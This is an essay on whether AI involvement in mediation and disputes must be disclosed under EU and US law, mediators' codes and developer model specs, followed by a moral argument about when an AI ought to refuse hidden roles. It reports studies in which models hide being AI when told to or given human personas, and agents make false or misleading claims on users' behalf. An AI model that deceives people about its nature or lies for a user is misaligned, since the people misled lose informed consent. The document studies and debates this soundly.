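The provider of an interactive AI must identify it as AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or runs it under their own name. Under the Act, an organization that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer. If Ana's employer buys a mediation chatbot, the maker must build in the notice, and the employer has no separate duty under Article 50 to tell her. If the employer develops the chatbot in-house, or retrains an existing one and runs it under its own name, the employer becomes the provider.

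Ben might also send an AI agent to negotiate for him. The European Commission expects such an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. This applies even if Ben uses it only for personal purposes, because the Act's exemption for private use covers users but not providers.

A broader exemption covers systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, along with their outputs. The Commission gives the example of a test of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Researchers must still follow data protection law and research ethics, but the disclosure duty might not have stopped a covert study like the one on r/changemyview even if it had taken place in the EU.

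### When a person sends the AI's words

Article 50 covers only direct interaction. The European Commission excludes cases in which a person stands between the AI and the reader, such as a customer service representative who uses AI to help write replies. Services that mix AI and human responses must disclose the AI's part unless its outputs "have been properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". So a mediator who reads each AI draft, changes what she disagrees with and sends the result herself has no duty under this rule to mention the AI.

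A service cannot avoid disclosure just by giving a human the option to step in. If the AI's messages go out automatically while a mediator watches several disputes at once, the service must tell Ana about the AI. The answer is less clear if the mediator pastes in every draft without reading it. A person has passed on the text, which suggests that Ana's interaction with the AI is indirect, but nobody has reviewed it. A court would have to decide how carefully the mediator must read the drafts.

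This legal boundary does not match what people object to in the experiments. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people learned that a human had reviewed the AI's work. Under the EU's rule, the same review can remove the duty to tell them about the AI.

The Commission also says the duty does not cover automated translation, transcription or text completion. Smart replies like those in the chats Hohenstein and colleagues studied would probably need no notice, since a person picks and sends each one.

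Deployers have their own duties in a few situations. They must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A city that publishes an AI's summary of a citizens' assembly could therefore omit the label if an official checked the text and the city took responsibility for it. The duty doesn't cover a private summary for five colleagues. Deployers must also tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them. The Act generally bans such systems at work, so Ana's employer could not solve the problem by giving notice.

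### Binding decisions and voluntary agreements

The Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Some tools for resolving disputes outside court are in this category, but the AI used in most mediation is not. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), such a tool is high-risk only if it helps a dispute resolution body to research and interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law to the facts, and if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

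Arbitration generally meets the second condition because the arbitrator's award binds both sides. Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, which the Commission treats as outside the category. But parties in the EU can ask a court to make a mediated agreement enforceable, giving it the same effect as a judgment. The Commission says legal effects depend on national law and need checking case by case.

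The classification affects disclosure because deployers of high-risk systems must tell people when the AI makes or helps make decisions about them. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A party to an arbitration may then have a right to know that an AI analyzed her case, but Ana would have no such right if an AI analyzed hers for a mediator. The two cases differ because the law protects people more strongly from imposed decisions than from persuasion, and a mediator can only persuade.

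Under 2025 amendments to the EU's directive on consumer disputes, the parties must be told when a dispute resolution body uses automated means in its decision-making, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. The rule covers decisions about whether to take a case and how to resolve it, but not purely administrative or technical tasks. It might cover an AI that proposes the size of a refund, but probably not one that only softens the wording of a mediator's emails.

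### Two American state laws

California's 2018 bot law forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. It therefore doesn't cover a bot that poses as a mediator in a quarrel between colleagues. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are almost entirely automated, which excludes a mediator who sends AI drafts from her own account.

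Utah passed a law on generative AI in 2024 and narrowed it a year later. A business that uses generative AI to talk to consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks. People in certain state-licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, for instance when the AI collects sensitive information and gives personal advice on legal or mental health matters. The second requirement could cover a therapist's chatbot, but it would help Ana only if her mediator held one of those licenses and the AI dealt with her directly.

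Both laws were written for commerce or elections, and neither gives the parties to a private mediation a general right to know whether AI is involved.

### What mediators' own codes require

Mediators' codes of conduct apply to the human mediator, whom Article 50 does not cover, but the best-known codes predate chatbots like ChatGPT and do not mention AI. Three American professional bodies adopted the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators in 2005. The first standard is self-determination, which means each party "makes free and informed choices as to process and outcome".

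Ana could argue that her choice of process was not informed, because she might have refused an AI's help. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey partly supports her, since people were less willing to join a deliberation when they knew an AI had a task in it. The mediator could reply that nobody expects mediators to list every tool they use or colleague they consult. That reply is convincing for a grammar checker, but much less so for an AI that wrote every message and proposed the terms.

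The standard on confidentiality has a more practical effect. A mediator must keep what the parties tell her confidential unless they agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. If she pastes Ana's messages into an outside company's chatbot, she may be sharing them with a third party, and she has to mention the AI to get permission. But the standard protects Ana's information, not her interest in knowing who wrote to her, so a mediator who runs an AI on her own computer could avoid the confidentiality problem without telling Ana about the AI.

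The standards also require mediators to be impartial and to disclose conflicts of interest. If the employer had told the AI to settle complaints cheaply, the mediator would have to address that bias even if Ana already knew an AI was involved. The codes therefore cover an AI's undisclosed aim more clearly than they cover undisclosed AI authorship.

Under the voluntary European Code of Conduct for Mediators (2004), mediators should make sure that the parties understand the process and the mediator's role, and that they have expressly agreed to the terms before mediation starts. A mediator could easily add a sentence about AI to those terms, but the code does not include this step.

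Under the Singapore Convention, a court may refuse to enforce a mediated settlement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards and a party would not have signed otherwise. A party who discovers hidden AI involvement could try this argument, but would have to show that the standards required disclosure and that they would not have signed had they known. The convention covers international commercial disputes and excludes employment matters, so Ana could not rely on it.

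#### Newer guidance

Arbitrators have more specific advice than these codes give mediators. In 2025, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators issued a guideline that encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about using AI and warns them not to let it make their decisions.

Recent warnings about AI in mediation have dealt with its use by the parties. Ellen Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (December 2026) that companies preparing for mediation may enter confidential settlement proposals or trade secrets into commercial AI tools, which could expose the information and waive the legal privilege that protects communications with lawyers. The Family Mediation Council, a British body, has cautioned separating couples against relying on AI for decisions about divorce, according to Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying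 on AI*. Neither warning covers what a mediator should disclose about the use of AI in her own drafts.

### The assistant who drafted an award

A South African case from before chatbots were widely used raises much the same question about a human assistant. In 1999, Peter Reynolds, a lawyer with some forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefit business for about 49 million rand. The parties agreed at a preliminary meeting that he would have an assistant, and later that the assistant would earn 300 rand an hour, but they never agreed on what the assistant would do.

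The assistant, Dario Milo, took notes, did research, discussed the merits of the case with Reynolds and wrote the first draft of the award. The sellers lost their claims and asked the courts to set the award aside, at first because of mistakes they said Reynolds had made. After they received fee schedules that showed how much Milo had done, they also argued that the judgment was really his. They said they had expected him to do research and secretarial work.

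The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (Smalberger, 2002) for two reasons. First, the parties had impliedly agreed to substantial help. Reynolds had written to them that the case seemed complex and had proposed a fairly high fee for his assistant's work outside the hearings. Research would naturally involve discussing the case and could reasonably lead to a draft. Second, Reynolds had still made the decision himself. He had told Milo his views before the drafting began, and he spent 15 hours considering, discussing and rewriting the draft. Nobody produced evidence against his account.

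An arbitrator could use an assistant's help only if the parties had agreed to it, and even then the assistant could "in no circumstances" take over the decision. Smalberger also advised arbitrators to agree with the parties on exactly what an assistant may do. Such an agreement would have prevented this dispute.

The case is only a limited defense of hidden AI, because the sellers knew that Reynolds had an assistant and were surprised only by how much the assistant did. Ana does not know that her mediation involves an AI, so it is hard to see how she could have agreed to its help, even implicitly. A mediator might argue that everyone now expects professionals to draft with AI, but Zhu and Molnar's readers did not. That argument will become stronger as the practice spreads.

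The court's second reason applies less directly to mediation, because Ana and Ben make the decision and the mediator only helps. A mediator who carefully rewrites an AI's draft shows that she exercised her own judgment, but the parties may still have lacked the information they needed to exercise theirs.

The case also does not show how much the discovery reduced trust. The sellers had just lost a claim worth millions and could not appeal, so they had a financial reason to attack the award whatever they thought of Reynolds. Their first complaint was not about Milo.

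#### From human assistants to AI

Milo, now a lawyer who handles AI disputes, applied the case to AI himself in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026). He argues that parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a substantial role if the process is transparent and they give informed consent. His example is a service that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes. The parties know what the AI does. It summarizes each side's submissions, the parties check the summaries and can correct them, and the AI then drafts an award that a human arbitrator reviews and finalizes.

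Milo expects courts to set aside awards when an arbitrator has effectively let AI decide. He cites reports that a Quebec court did so in a case that came to light through invented legal citations. In July 2026, South African judge Ingrid Opperman found 11 errors in another judge's ruling, including a reference to a case that did not exist. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case but made no finding that the judge had used it. She wrote that judicial authority "must remain human, accountable and transparent".

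The AI's mistakes exposed these cases. Mediators seldom cite legal precedents in messages to the parties, so covert AI use in mediation is less likely to leave that kind of evidence.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish documents on how their models should behave. These documents affect models mainly through training, and they can apply where the law does not, including to a model that an employer has told not to disclose its involvement.

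Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It distinguishes operators, the businesses that build services on Claude, from users, the people who talk to Claude. Under the constitution, an operator may give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude should not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the operator tells it to. Claude should also be honest with people it does not work for. If it negotiates with Ana on Ben's behalf, it may pursue his interests but should not lie to her.

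These honesty rules cover what Claude asserts on its own behalf. When Claude drafts a message for a mediator to send, the mediator is the speaker. Claude must then judge in each case whether the draft could help cause harm, but undisclosed drafting is not banned in itself. Claude may not know whether the mediator intends to disclose its help.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, prohibit models by default from misleading the user, either through false statements or by withholding information that would change the user's understanding. Explicit instructions can override this default. The rule also covers only honesty toward the user, who in a mediation could be the mediator alone. An AI that drafts for her can be completely open with her without Ana and Ben knowing that it is involved.

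#### Whether models follow such rules

Models do not always disclose that they are AI, especially when instructed otherwise. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the AI concealed that it was an AI even when a participant asked directly, but one conversation can't show how often this happens.

Alex Diep tested the question on a larger scale in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025). He gave 16 openly available models professional roles and asked them where their expertise came from. In reply to the first question, they disclosed that they were AI about 31% of the time as financial advisers, but less than 4% of the time as neurosurgeons. Disclosure became much more common when their instructions explicitly permitted it, which suggests that many models could have disclosed that they were AI but stayed in the role instead.

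The questions were about expertise, so a model could stay in its role without flatly denying that it was an AI. The models were also ones anyone can download, so the results are weak evidence about how well Claude follows Anthropic's constitution. The results are more relevant to an employer who runs such a model as a mediator and gives it a human name.

### Where nobody has to disclose

The table applies these rules to the six roles an AI can play in a deliberation or dispute. It assumes that the exchange takes place in the EU, has no research purpose and does not end in a binding decision. California's law would add a duty only if a bot was used to promote a sale or to try to influence an election.

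| The AI's role | Article 50 | Mediators' codes | Anthropic's constitution | Does anyone have a clear duty to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts for one party | No duty if the party sends the message | Do not apply to the parties | No general duty | No |
| Poses as a participant | The provider must ensure disclosure | Do not apply | Claude must not pass as human | Yes, the provider |
| Moderates a discussion directly | The provider must ensure disclosure | Usually do not apply | Claude must not pass as human | Yes, the provider |
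| Summarizes a group's views for an organizer | No duty for private text, or for public text with human review and editorial responsibility | Apply only if a mediator uses the summary | No general duty | Usually not |
| Mediates directly | The provider must ensure disclosure | Written for human mediators | Claude must not pass as human | Yes, the provider |
| Drafts for a human mediator | No duty if she properly reviews and sends the text | Require informed choice but do not mention AI | No general duty | No, though sharing the parties' messages with an AI company may require their consent |

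## Whether an AI should refuse undisclosed roles in conflict resolution

There is a moral case for having an AI refuse a hidden role in a dispute, even where no law, professional code or developer's rule forbids it. The case does not require the AI to have duties of its own, because the people who train and instruct it decide how it responds. The case is strongest when the AI would pass as a human mediator, and much weaker when it would only help somebody write.

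### The argument

1. People in a dispute rely on beliefs about who is mediating. (Empirical)
2. Hiding a fact that they rely on undermines their consent. (Moral)
3. Discovery can damage the agreement and the parties' relationship, as well as trust in the AI. (Empirical)
4. An AI that millions of people use sets a policy with each response, so its developer should judge the response as a policy. (Partly empirical)

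Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to refuse even if nobody ever finds out. Premise 3 adds a reason that depends on the chance of discovery, and premise 4 strengthens both.

The AI penalty in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey suggests that some people care who mediates. But the penalty was small on average, and the chatbot mediator in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* did not significantly change people's willingness to accept a proposal. These averages don't show how many people would have refused outright, and the argument requires only that some would have.

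People can also rely on something they have never thought about. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier says she trusts her plumber not to plant explosives in her basement, but she would never think to put that in a contract. Ana may have relied on having a human mediator in the same way, so her failure to ask does not show that she didn't care.

Whether hiding such a fact undermines consent is a moral question on which ordinary opinion is lenient. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found that most laypeople think a person can consent despite being defrauded, which contradicts the leading theories. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) discusses the hypothesis that people think a lie defeats consent only if it concerns the core of what someone agreed to, not a side matter. On this hypothesis, people would think the hidden AI defeats Ana's consent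 if she agreed to have a person hear both sides, but perhaps not if she only wanted help splitting the credit.

People may say that Ana consented and still think the mediator wronged her, so lay opinion does not settle the matter. Research ethics is stricter. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. By that standard, the mediator should have told Ana about the AI if knowing might have led her to refuse.

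No published experiment appears to have tested the claim about agreements. Learning about the AI could damage the parties' relationship or strengthen it. If Ben knew about the AI all along, Ana will probably blame him too, but if neither of them knew, their shared anger at the mediator might bring them closer.

The biggest difference between an AI and a human mediator is that the AI's choice is in effect a policy. A human who conceals something makes a decision about one dispute, but a widely used AI responds in much the same way to everyone who sends it the same request. If it accepted a million hidden roles a year and people discovered 1% of them, each of those 10,000 discoveries could make other people doubt their own mediators.

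A traditional defense of occasional secrecy is weaker for an AI model that runs as many copies. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness, and thought a lie could be right if such lies stayed rare and the public did not learn that they were acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he saw a limit to this defense. Among enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while believing that "persons similarly conditioned" should not tell it, because a liar would have no reason to expect the others to act differently. Copies of one AI model fit that description very closely. If one copy accepts a hidden role for some reason, the others probably will too, so the exception stays rare only if the reason is rare and hard to fake.

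### Two tests for secrecy

Under Baier's test, trust between two people is morally bad to the extent that it relies on things that cannot survive the other person's knowing about that reliance. Her example is a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. He may count on her fear of him to keep her loyal, or she may count on his not noticing what she does behind his back. Her fear and his inattention tend to weaken once the other person knows they are being relied on. Love, a shared concern or pride in one's work can survive that knowledge.

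A mediator who hides the AI because Ana would otherwise walk out fails the test, because the mediator is relying on her ignorance. If Ana would not mind the AI, the same silence may pass. Whether an undisclosed AI passes the test therefore depends on how the people concerned would react, which is partly an empirical question.

Experiments on exposure do not answer that question directly. Baier calls trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. She means that a slow and painful discovery can destroy trust that would have survived the knowledge itself. Early disclosure comes closer to her test of whether trust survives that knowledge. In Long and colleagues' experiment, early disclosure left readers' trust in the CDC almost unchanged, although exposure by the news damaged it, so their trust seems to pass the test.

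Baier admits that her test deals with only two people at a time and barely applies to brief encounters. A mediation involves at least three people and may last only an afternoon. She also accepts that some ignorance is proper, as when citizens trust intelligence officers to keep secrets from them.

Immanuel Kant's publicity principle, from his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, applies to policies rather than relationships. Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind the action, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose by provoking everyone's opposition. Kant had politics and law in mind, so applying the principle to a private mediation stretches it. He also used it only to rule maxims out, so a maxim that passes may still be wrong.

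Suppose a mediation service follows the maxim "We use an AI and say nothing to clients who would object." If it announced this, those clients would start asking questions or leave, so the maxim fails the publicity principle. But the service could safely announce the same conduct as "We use whatever drafting tools we find helpful." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general problem with the principle, because vaguer maxims pass more easily. The principle can also be too strict, since having to keep the date of a police raid secret does not make the raid unjust.

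The encyclopedia takes a partial solution from the philosopher David Luban. If publicity would defeat a maxim, that is a sign of injustice only when the opposition rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Criminals have no such grounds for escaping a raid, but Ana has them for refusing an AI mediator, because mediation is normally voluntary and she can leave it for almost any reason. This suggests testing the wording that mentions what she could reasonably object to.

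### Objections and replies

Disclosure may prevent people from reaching a settlement they badly need. A separating couple, for example, may be unable to afford lawyers or a human mediator. An AI could help them agree on the care of their children within a week, but if the father refuses to deal with a machine, his prejudice could leave the mother and children in a court case for the next year. He might come to accept the AI if he tried it, since participants in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* became much less skeptical after going through the process.

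That loss is real. But the father is entitled to decide how he negotiates about his own children, and the mother's need for a settlement does not justify hiding the AI from him. Such losses may also be less common than the example suggests, because the AI penalty in the German survey was small and DeepMind's groups benefited from an AI they knew about. Someone could also explain the AI to the father and offer him a non-binding trial session. The objection is harder to answer when a refusal would lead to deaths and there is no time to explain.

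Another objection is that nobody discloses using a spell-checker, and there is no obvious point at which help with spelling becomes help that people must disclose. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for policy and development research, one professional compared AI to a secretary who helps type a letter. Another thought disclosure was unnecessary once a human reviewer had checked the content. A participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) said that AI use "doesn't matter to the reader". Disclosing minor help could also mislead people, since most of Altay and Gilardi's participants took an AI label to mean complete automation.

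The line between AI help that should be disclosed and help that needn't be is blurred, but some cases are clear. It helps to ask whether the AI did something that the other person was counting on a human to do. Someone in mediation isn't counting on the mediator to spell unaided, but may be counting on the mediator to weigh both sides' claims. Similarly, a secretary who typed the letter needs no mention, but one who chose the terms of the settlement probably does. Writers are also poor judges of what matters to readers, and many people who use AI themselves still think less of others who do.

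People in disputes may take advice in private, and they can have a lawyer or a friend draft their letters without telling the other side. A duty to disclose AI advice would most burden people who cannot afford a lawyer. Even the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, allows an agent to make a contract without revealing who they represent.

This objection holds when the AI advises only one side. Ana knows that Ben is pursuing his own interests, so she does not expect his adviser to be fair to her, as she would a mediator. The comparison with agency law is also limited. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that if an agent conceals the person behind a deal, the other party can treat the agent as that person. Ana could therefore hold a human agent to the deal, but not a chatbot, because she cannot sue it.

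A private adviser may keep secrets but should not lie. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for people, adapts the duties of confidentiality and candor from agency law, so an agent must not reveal a person's sensitive facts or bargaining limit, or make false factual claims on that person's behalf. *Loyal Agents* (2026) likewise lets an agent choose what to reveal but requires it to be truthful, though it acknowledges that the line between strategic ambiguity and deception is unsettled.

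Current AI agents often deceive others when told to keep something private. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had agents divide up work in a simulated company. Two of the employees had privately refused to work with a colleague because of past harassment. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private, and other agents pressed them for reasons. Among agents built on openly available models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague. Of these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled others with true statements. The remaining 28 did not deceive anyone, mostly because they declined to explain, which shows that an agent can keep a secret honestly. Two closed models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, made false claims less often, in 6 of 40 cases.

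The duty to disclose may belong to the user alone. A mediator answers to her clients and her profession, and she knows the situation better than the AI does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, which would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If AIs refused undisclosed roles on that basis, a few companies could end up setting the norms for millions of private disputes.

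This objection is persuasive when a mediator reads a draft and sends it as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust describes Baier's view that people we trust can betray us, whereas mere reliance can only end in disappointment. The mediator can betray Ana, but the mediator's software probably can't. The objection fails when the AI writes to Ana directly and says that it is human, because the false statement reaches her without going through a user. A company can forbid its product to lie about what it is without settling many moral questions. Even where the main duty is the user's, helping her break it can be wrong, just as an interpreter who knows that his client is cheating the listener shares some of the blame.

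An AI also often cannot tell whether a mediator's clients know it is involved. It may see only the mediator's instruction, and not the meeting where the mediator told them. Suppose 1,000 mediators ask for drafts and 800 of them have told their clients about the AI. Refusing every request would deny help to those 800 honest mediators in order to stop the other 200. The 200 could get around a more selective rule by lying about what they had told their clients.

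That is a good reason not to refuse on suspicion, but the AI can still ask about disclosure. Answering would take each of the 800 a few seconds. Some of the 200 may never have thought about disclosure and will now tell their clients, while those who lie to the AI will at least do so knowingly. Other requests are less ambiguous. An operator who instructs an AI to deny being an AI evidently expects to deceive somebody.

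Finally, a refusal may send people to a less careful tool. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, asked six AI models in text conversations whether they were human or AI. When the models were instructed not to say they were AI, each admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. An operator refused by one model can therefore easily find another. Ana would still be deceived, and the new model may be worse at protecting her secrets or calming an angry exchange.

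The answer depends on how many users switch. Let *h* be the harm that the careful tool does when somebody uses it covertly, *H* the harm that the careless tool does, and *s* the share of refused users who switch to it. If the others disclose their AI or do without one, refusal reduces the total harm when:

*s* < *h* / *H*

If the careless tool does twice as much harm, refusal helps as long as fewer than half of users switch to it. Nobody appears to have measured *s*, the share who switch. The formula overstates the case for refusal by leaving out any good that the hidden mediation would have done. But it also leaves out the value of an AI that people know will never pose as human, and an AI can earn that reputation only by refusing consistently.

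### Options short of refusal

Several of these objections apply mainly to a flat refusal, and an AI can often do something milder.

An AI can ask the user, "Do both of them know that you are using an AI?" One such question is usually enough, and the AI should normally accept the answer, because its role is not to investigate and repeated questions would insult honest users.

An AI that declines to join a dispute without disclosing that it is an AI could offer to do the same work openly, as a labeled moderator. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* recommends letting teams accept, defer or dismiss an AI mediator's interventions. People would then control what the AI does as well as whether it takes part.

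The AI can draft the disclosure. This may be the most useful option, because a mediator who is willing to mention the AI may not know how. Ana's mediator could write: "I use an AI to help me draft messages. I read and change each draft, and I decide what to send. Please tell me if you would rather I didn't." This also corrects the common assumption that the AI does everything, though it is true only if she does read the drafts. If the parties' messages go to an outside company, she should add that.

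An AI can also accept the role and decline only the false identity. Gausen and colleagues distinguish an AI's role from its identity. An AI can play the role of a math tutor, or even a girlfriend, but should say that it is an AI when somebody asks whether it is human. By the same reasoning, an AI can act as a mediator called Sam and leave out the claim to be a person. It should also tell the operator that it has left this out, because otherwise it would be hiding something from the operator.

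### Six cases

#### A message to a spouse

If a woman asks an AI to help her write to her husband after a quarrel, the AI should help. She is entitled to private advice, she will decide what to send, and her husband does not expect her to be neutral. The greater risk is that the message will no longer be her own. Khadpe and colleagues found that readers learn less about a sender's warmth from an apology when they know that AI helped write it. The AI could ask her what she regrets and build the message from her answers. If she asked it to answer all of her husband's messages automatically for a month, the AI should decline unless he knew, because he would no longer be talking to his wife.

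#### Draft proposals for a human mediator

If a mediator describes a dispute and asks an AI for three possible settlements, the AI can supply them, ask whether the parties know it is involved, and offer a sentence disclosing its role. Refusing would be excessive, since the mediator may have already told the parties and will make her own choice. Another danger is that mediators may rely too heavily on AI summaries that misrepresent what a party wants, as Bergen and Kraus warn in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. The AI should therefore explain which interests each proposal is meant to serve, so the mediator can check them.

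The answer changes if the mediator replies that the parties must never find out because they have said they do not want AI involved. She is asking the AI to help override a choice she knows they have made. The AI should decline to draft for that mediation, though it could still explain negotiation methods in general terms.

#### Posing as a human mediator

The clearest case for refusal is when an operator tells an AI to introduce itself as "Daniel, a mediator with 20 years' experience" and to deny being an AI. The AI would be speaking to the parties directly, they would rely on the false claim, and the practice would stop working if it were made public. The AI should decline the false identity and offer to mediate as an AI.

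A mediator's AI should identify itself at the start rather than wait to be asked. Gausen and colleagues defend a minimum rule that an AI must answer truthfully when asked, partly because people who enjoy role-play do not want constant reminders. Unlike Ana, though, those people already know they are talking to an AI, and the researchers acknowledge that their rule cannot help people who never think to ask.

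Even a harmless persona can make a model less likely to admit that it is an AI. When the researchers gave models a human name and age, the share of truthful answers fell from almost 100% to under 50% for most models in text conversations. An operator who wants to call an AI mediator Sam should test whether it still admits to being an AI.

#### Calming a forum

The moderators of an online forum might want an AI to join a bitter argument, posing as an ordinary member, and calm it down. This would be much milder than the Zurich team's experiment, because the moderators aren't selling anything and the AI wouldn't invent a tragic past. Everyone in the argument might benefit.

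The AI should still refuse to pose as a member. The parties would credit a fellow member with patience and goodwill that no member had shown. If they found out, they might also doubt other calm and reasonable strangers on the forum. Baier's test would miss this wider damage because it covers one relationship at a time, a limit she recognized. Secrecy may not be needed, since ArgumentBot drew more arguments out of groups even when its name identified it as an AI moderator. The AI can offer to take part under such a name.

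#### Agreeing not to know

Two business partners sign up for a service that has human and AI mediators. Both agree not to learn which kind they have until the mediation ends. Strictly speaking, this is not covert involvement, because everyone affected has agreed to it.

Research ethics offers a model for this. Wendler's *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (1996) proposed telling people before they enroll that a study involves deception, and called their agreement "second order consent". On a research-ethics blog, Amy Davis compares this with placebo trials, in which patients know they have an even chance of getting the real drug but don't know whether they got it.

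The AI can accept the role if both partners agreed freely and can end the arrangement when they like. An employee whose boss proposed it might not feel free to refuse. If both did agree freely, their trust passes Baier's test, because each knows that the service relies on an ignorance they have chosen. The maxim also passes Kant's test, because the service announces it to every client. If one partner asks whether the mediator is human, the AI can avoid lying by replying that they agreed not to know yet. Human mediators must give the same reply, because if they said they were human, clients could identify the AI by its refusal to say. The service might still break the European Union's disclosure rule, which has no obvious exception for such agreements.

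#### A secret channel

An AI could carry messages between two armed groups that are close to fighting. The talks may have to stay secret from everyone but the two leaders, because either leader would lose his followers if they learned he was talking to the enemy. Both leaders can still know that they are dealing with an AI, and in that case the AI has no strong reason to refuse.

The harder case is a commander who will listen only to a human, when there is perhaps an hour to prevent a massacre. Sidgwick's view could justify deceiving him. Kantians disagree. *Making the Ideal Real* argues that we have a duty not to keep our maxims secret, even when dealing with evil. It opposes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks evil can sometimes justify sidestepping the moral law. If the facts were certain, many people would think saving hundreds of lives mattered more than the commander's right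 to know who wrote to him.

But an AI can rarely be certain, and anyone who wants it to pose as human can claim that lives are at stake. Discovery could also restart the fighting and discredit the next mediator. A human negotiator could often avoid the problem by reading the AI's drafts and sending the messages herself. The commander would then be dealing with a person, who could judge the emergency and take responsibility for not disclosing the AI's help.

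### An absolute rule or a presumption

An absolute rule would have the AI refuse every undisclosed role. People could depend on it without knowing anything about the case, and nobody could talk the AI out of it by claiming an emergency. The rule also protects against the AI's own bad reasoning, since an AI that can make exceptions may persuade itself that one applies. In Taraz and colleagues' experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it. Eighteen of them then argued the doubt away, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true.

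However, the absolute rule is wrong when a wife wants advice or a mediator has already told her clients about the AI. If it made no exception for agreements, it would also override the business partners' choice not to know.

Under a presumption of refusal, an AI would decline undisclosed roles unless there were good reasons to accept them. *Who are you?* (2026), a study in which an AI imitated particular people, recommends a presumption against AI impersonation in everyday life. It says people who use such systems should generally disclose the AI and obtain consent, with exceptions for narrow, low-stakes situations. But it is hard to decide who should judge whether the stakes are low. Ana's employer may consider credit for one project trivial even if it matters to Ana.

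Consent is a better reason to lift the presumption, if it comes from the people who would otherwise be deceived. Neither Ben nor the employer can consent on Ana's behalf. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) follows the more usual approach of letting users or developers override defaults, though it also contains some fixed rules. But in a hidden mediation, the user or developer may be the one hiding the AI's involvement.

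An AI can combine the two approaches. It could follow an absolute rule never to claim to be human to someone who sincerely wants to know, and a presumption against taking other hidden roles in mediation. Neither would cover private advice to one side. The rule is narrow enough to leave little room for argument, and the presumption can take account of what people have agreed to.

Writing such a rule into an AI's instructions will not make the AI follow it reliably. When Gausen and colleagues told models always to disclose that they were AI, but also told them to hide it, the models disclosed it less than 25% of the time. In Taraz and colleagues' experiment, telling agents never to lie on an employee's behalf did not reduce false claims. Developers would probably have to train the rule into the model and test whether the model follows it under pressure.

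Even the narrow rule forbids a lie that might stop a massacre. A developer could make an exception for such emergencies. But if it published the exception, commanders would have reason to doubt any unseen mediator who claimed to be human, and the lie might no longer work. If it kept the exception secret, everyone else would be relying on a false guarantee. Sidgwick might have accepted a secret exception, but it fails both Kant's test and Baier's.
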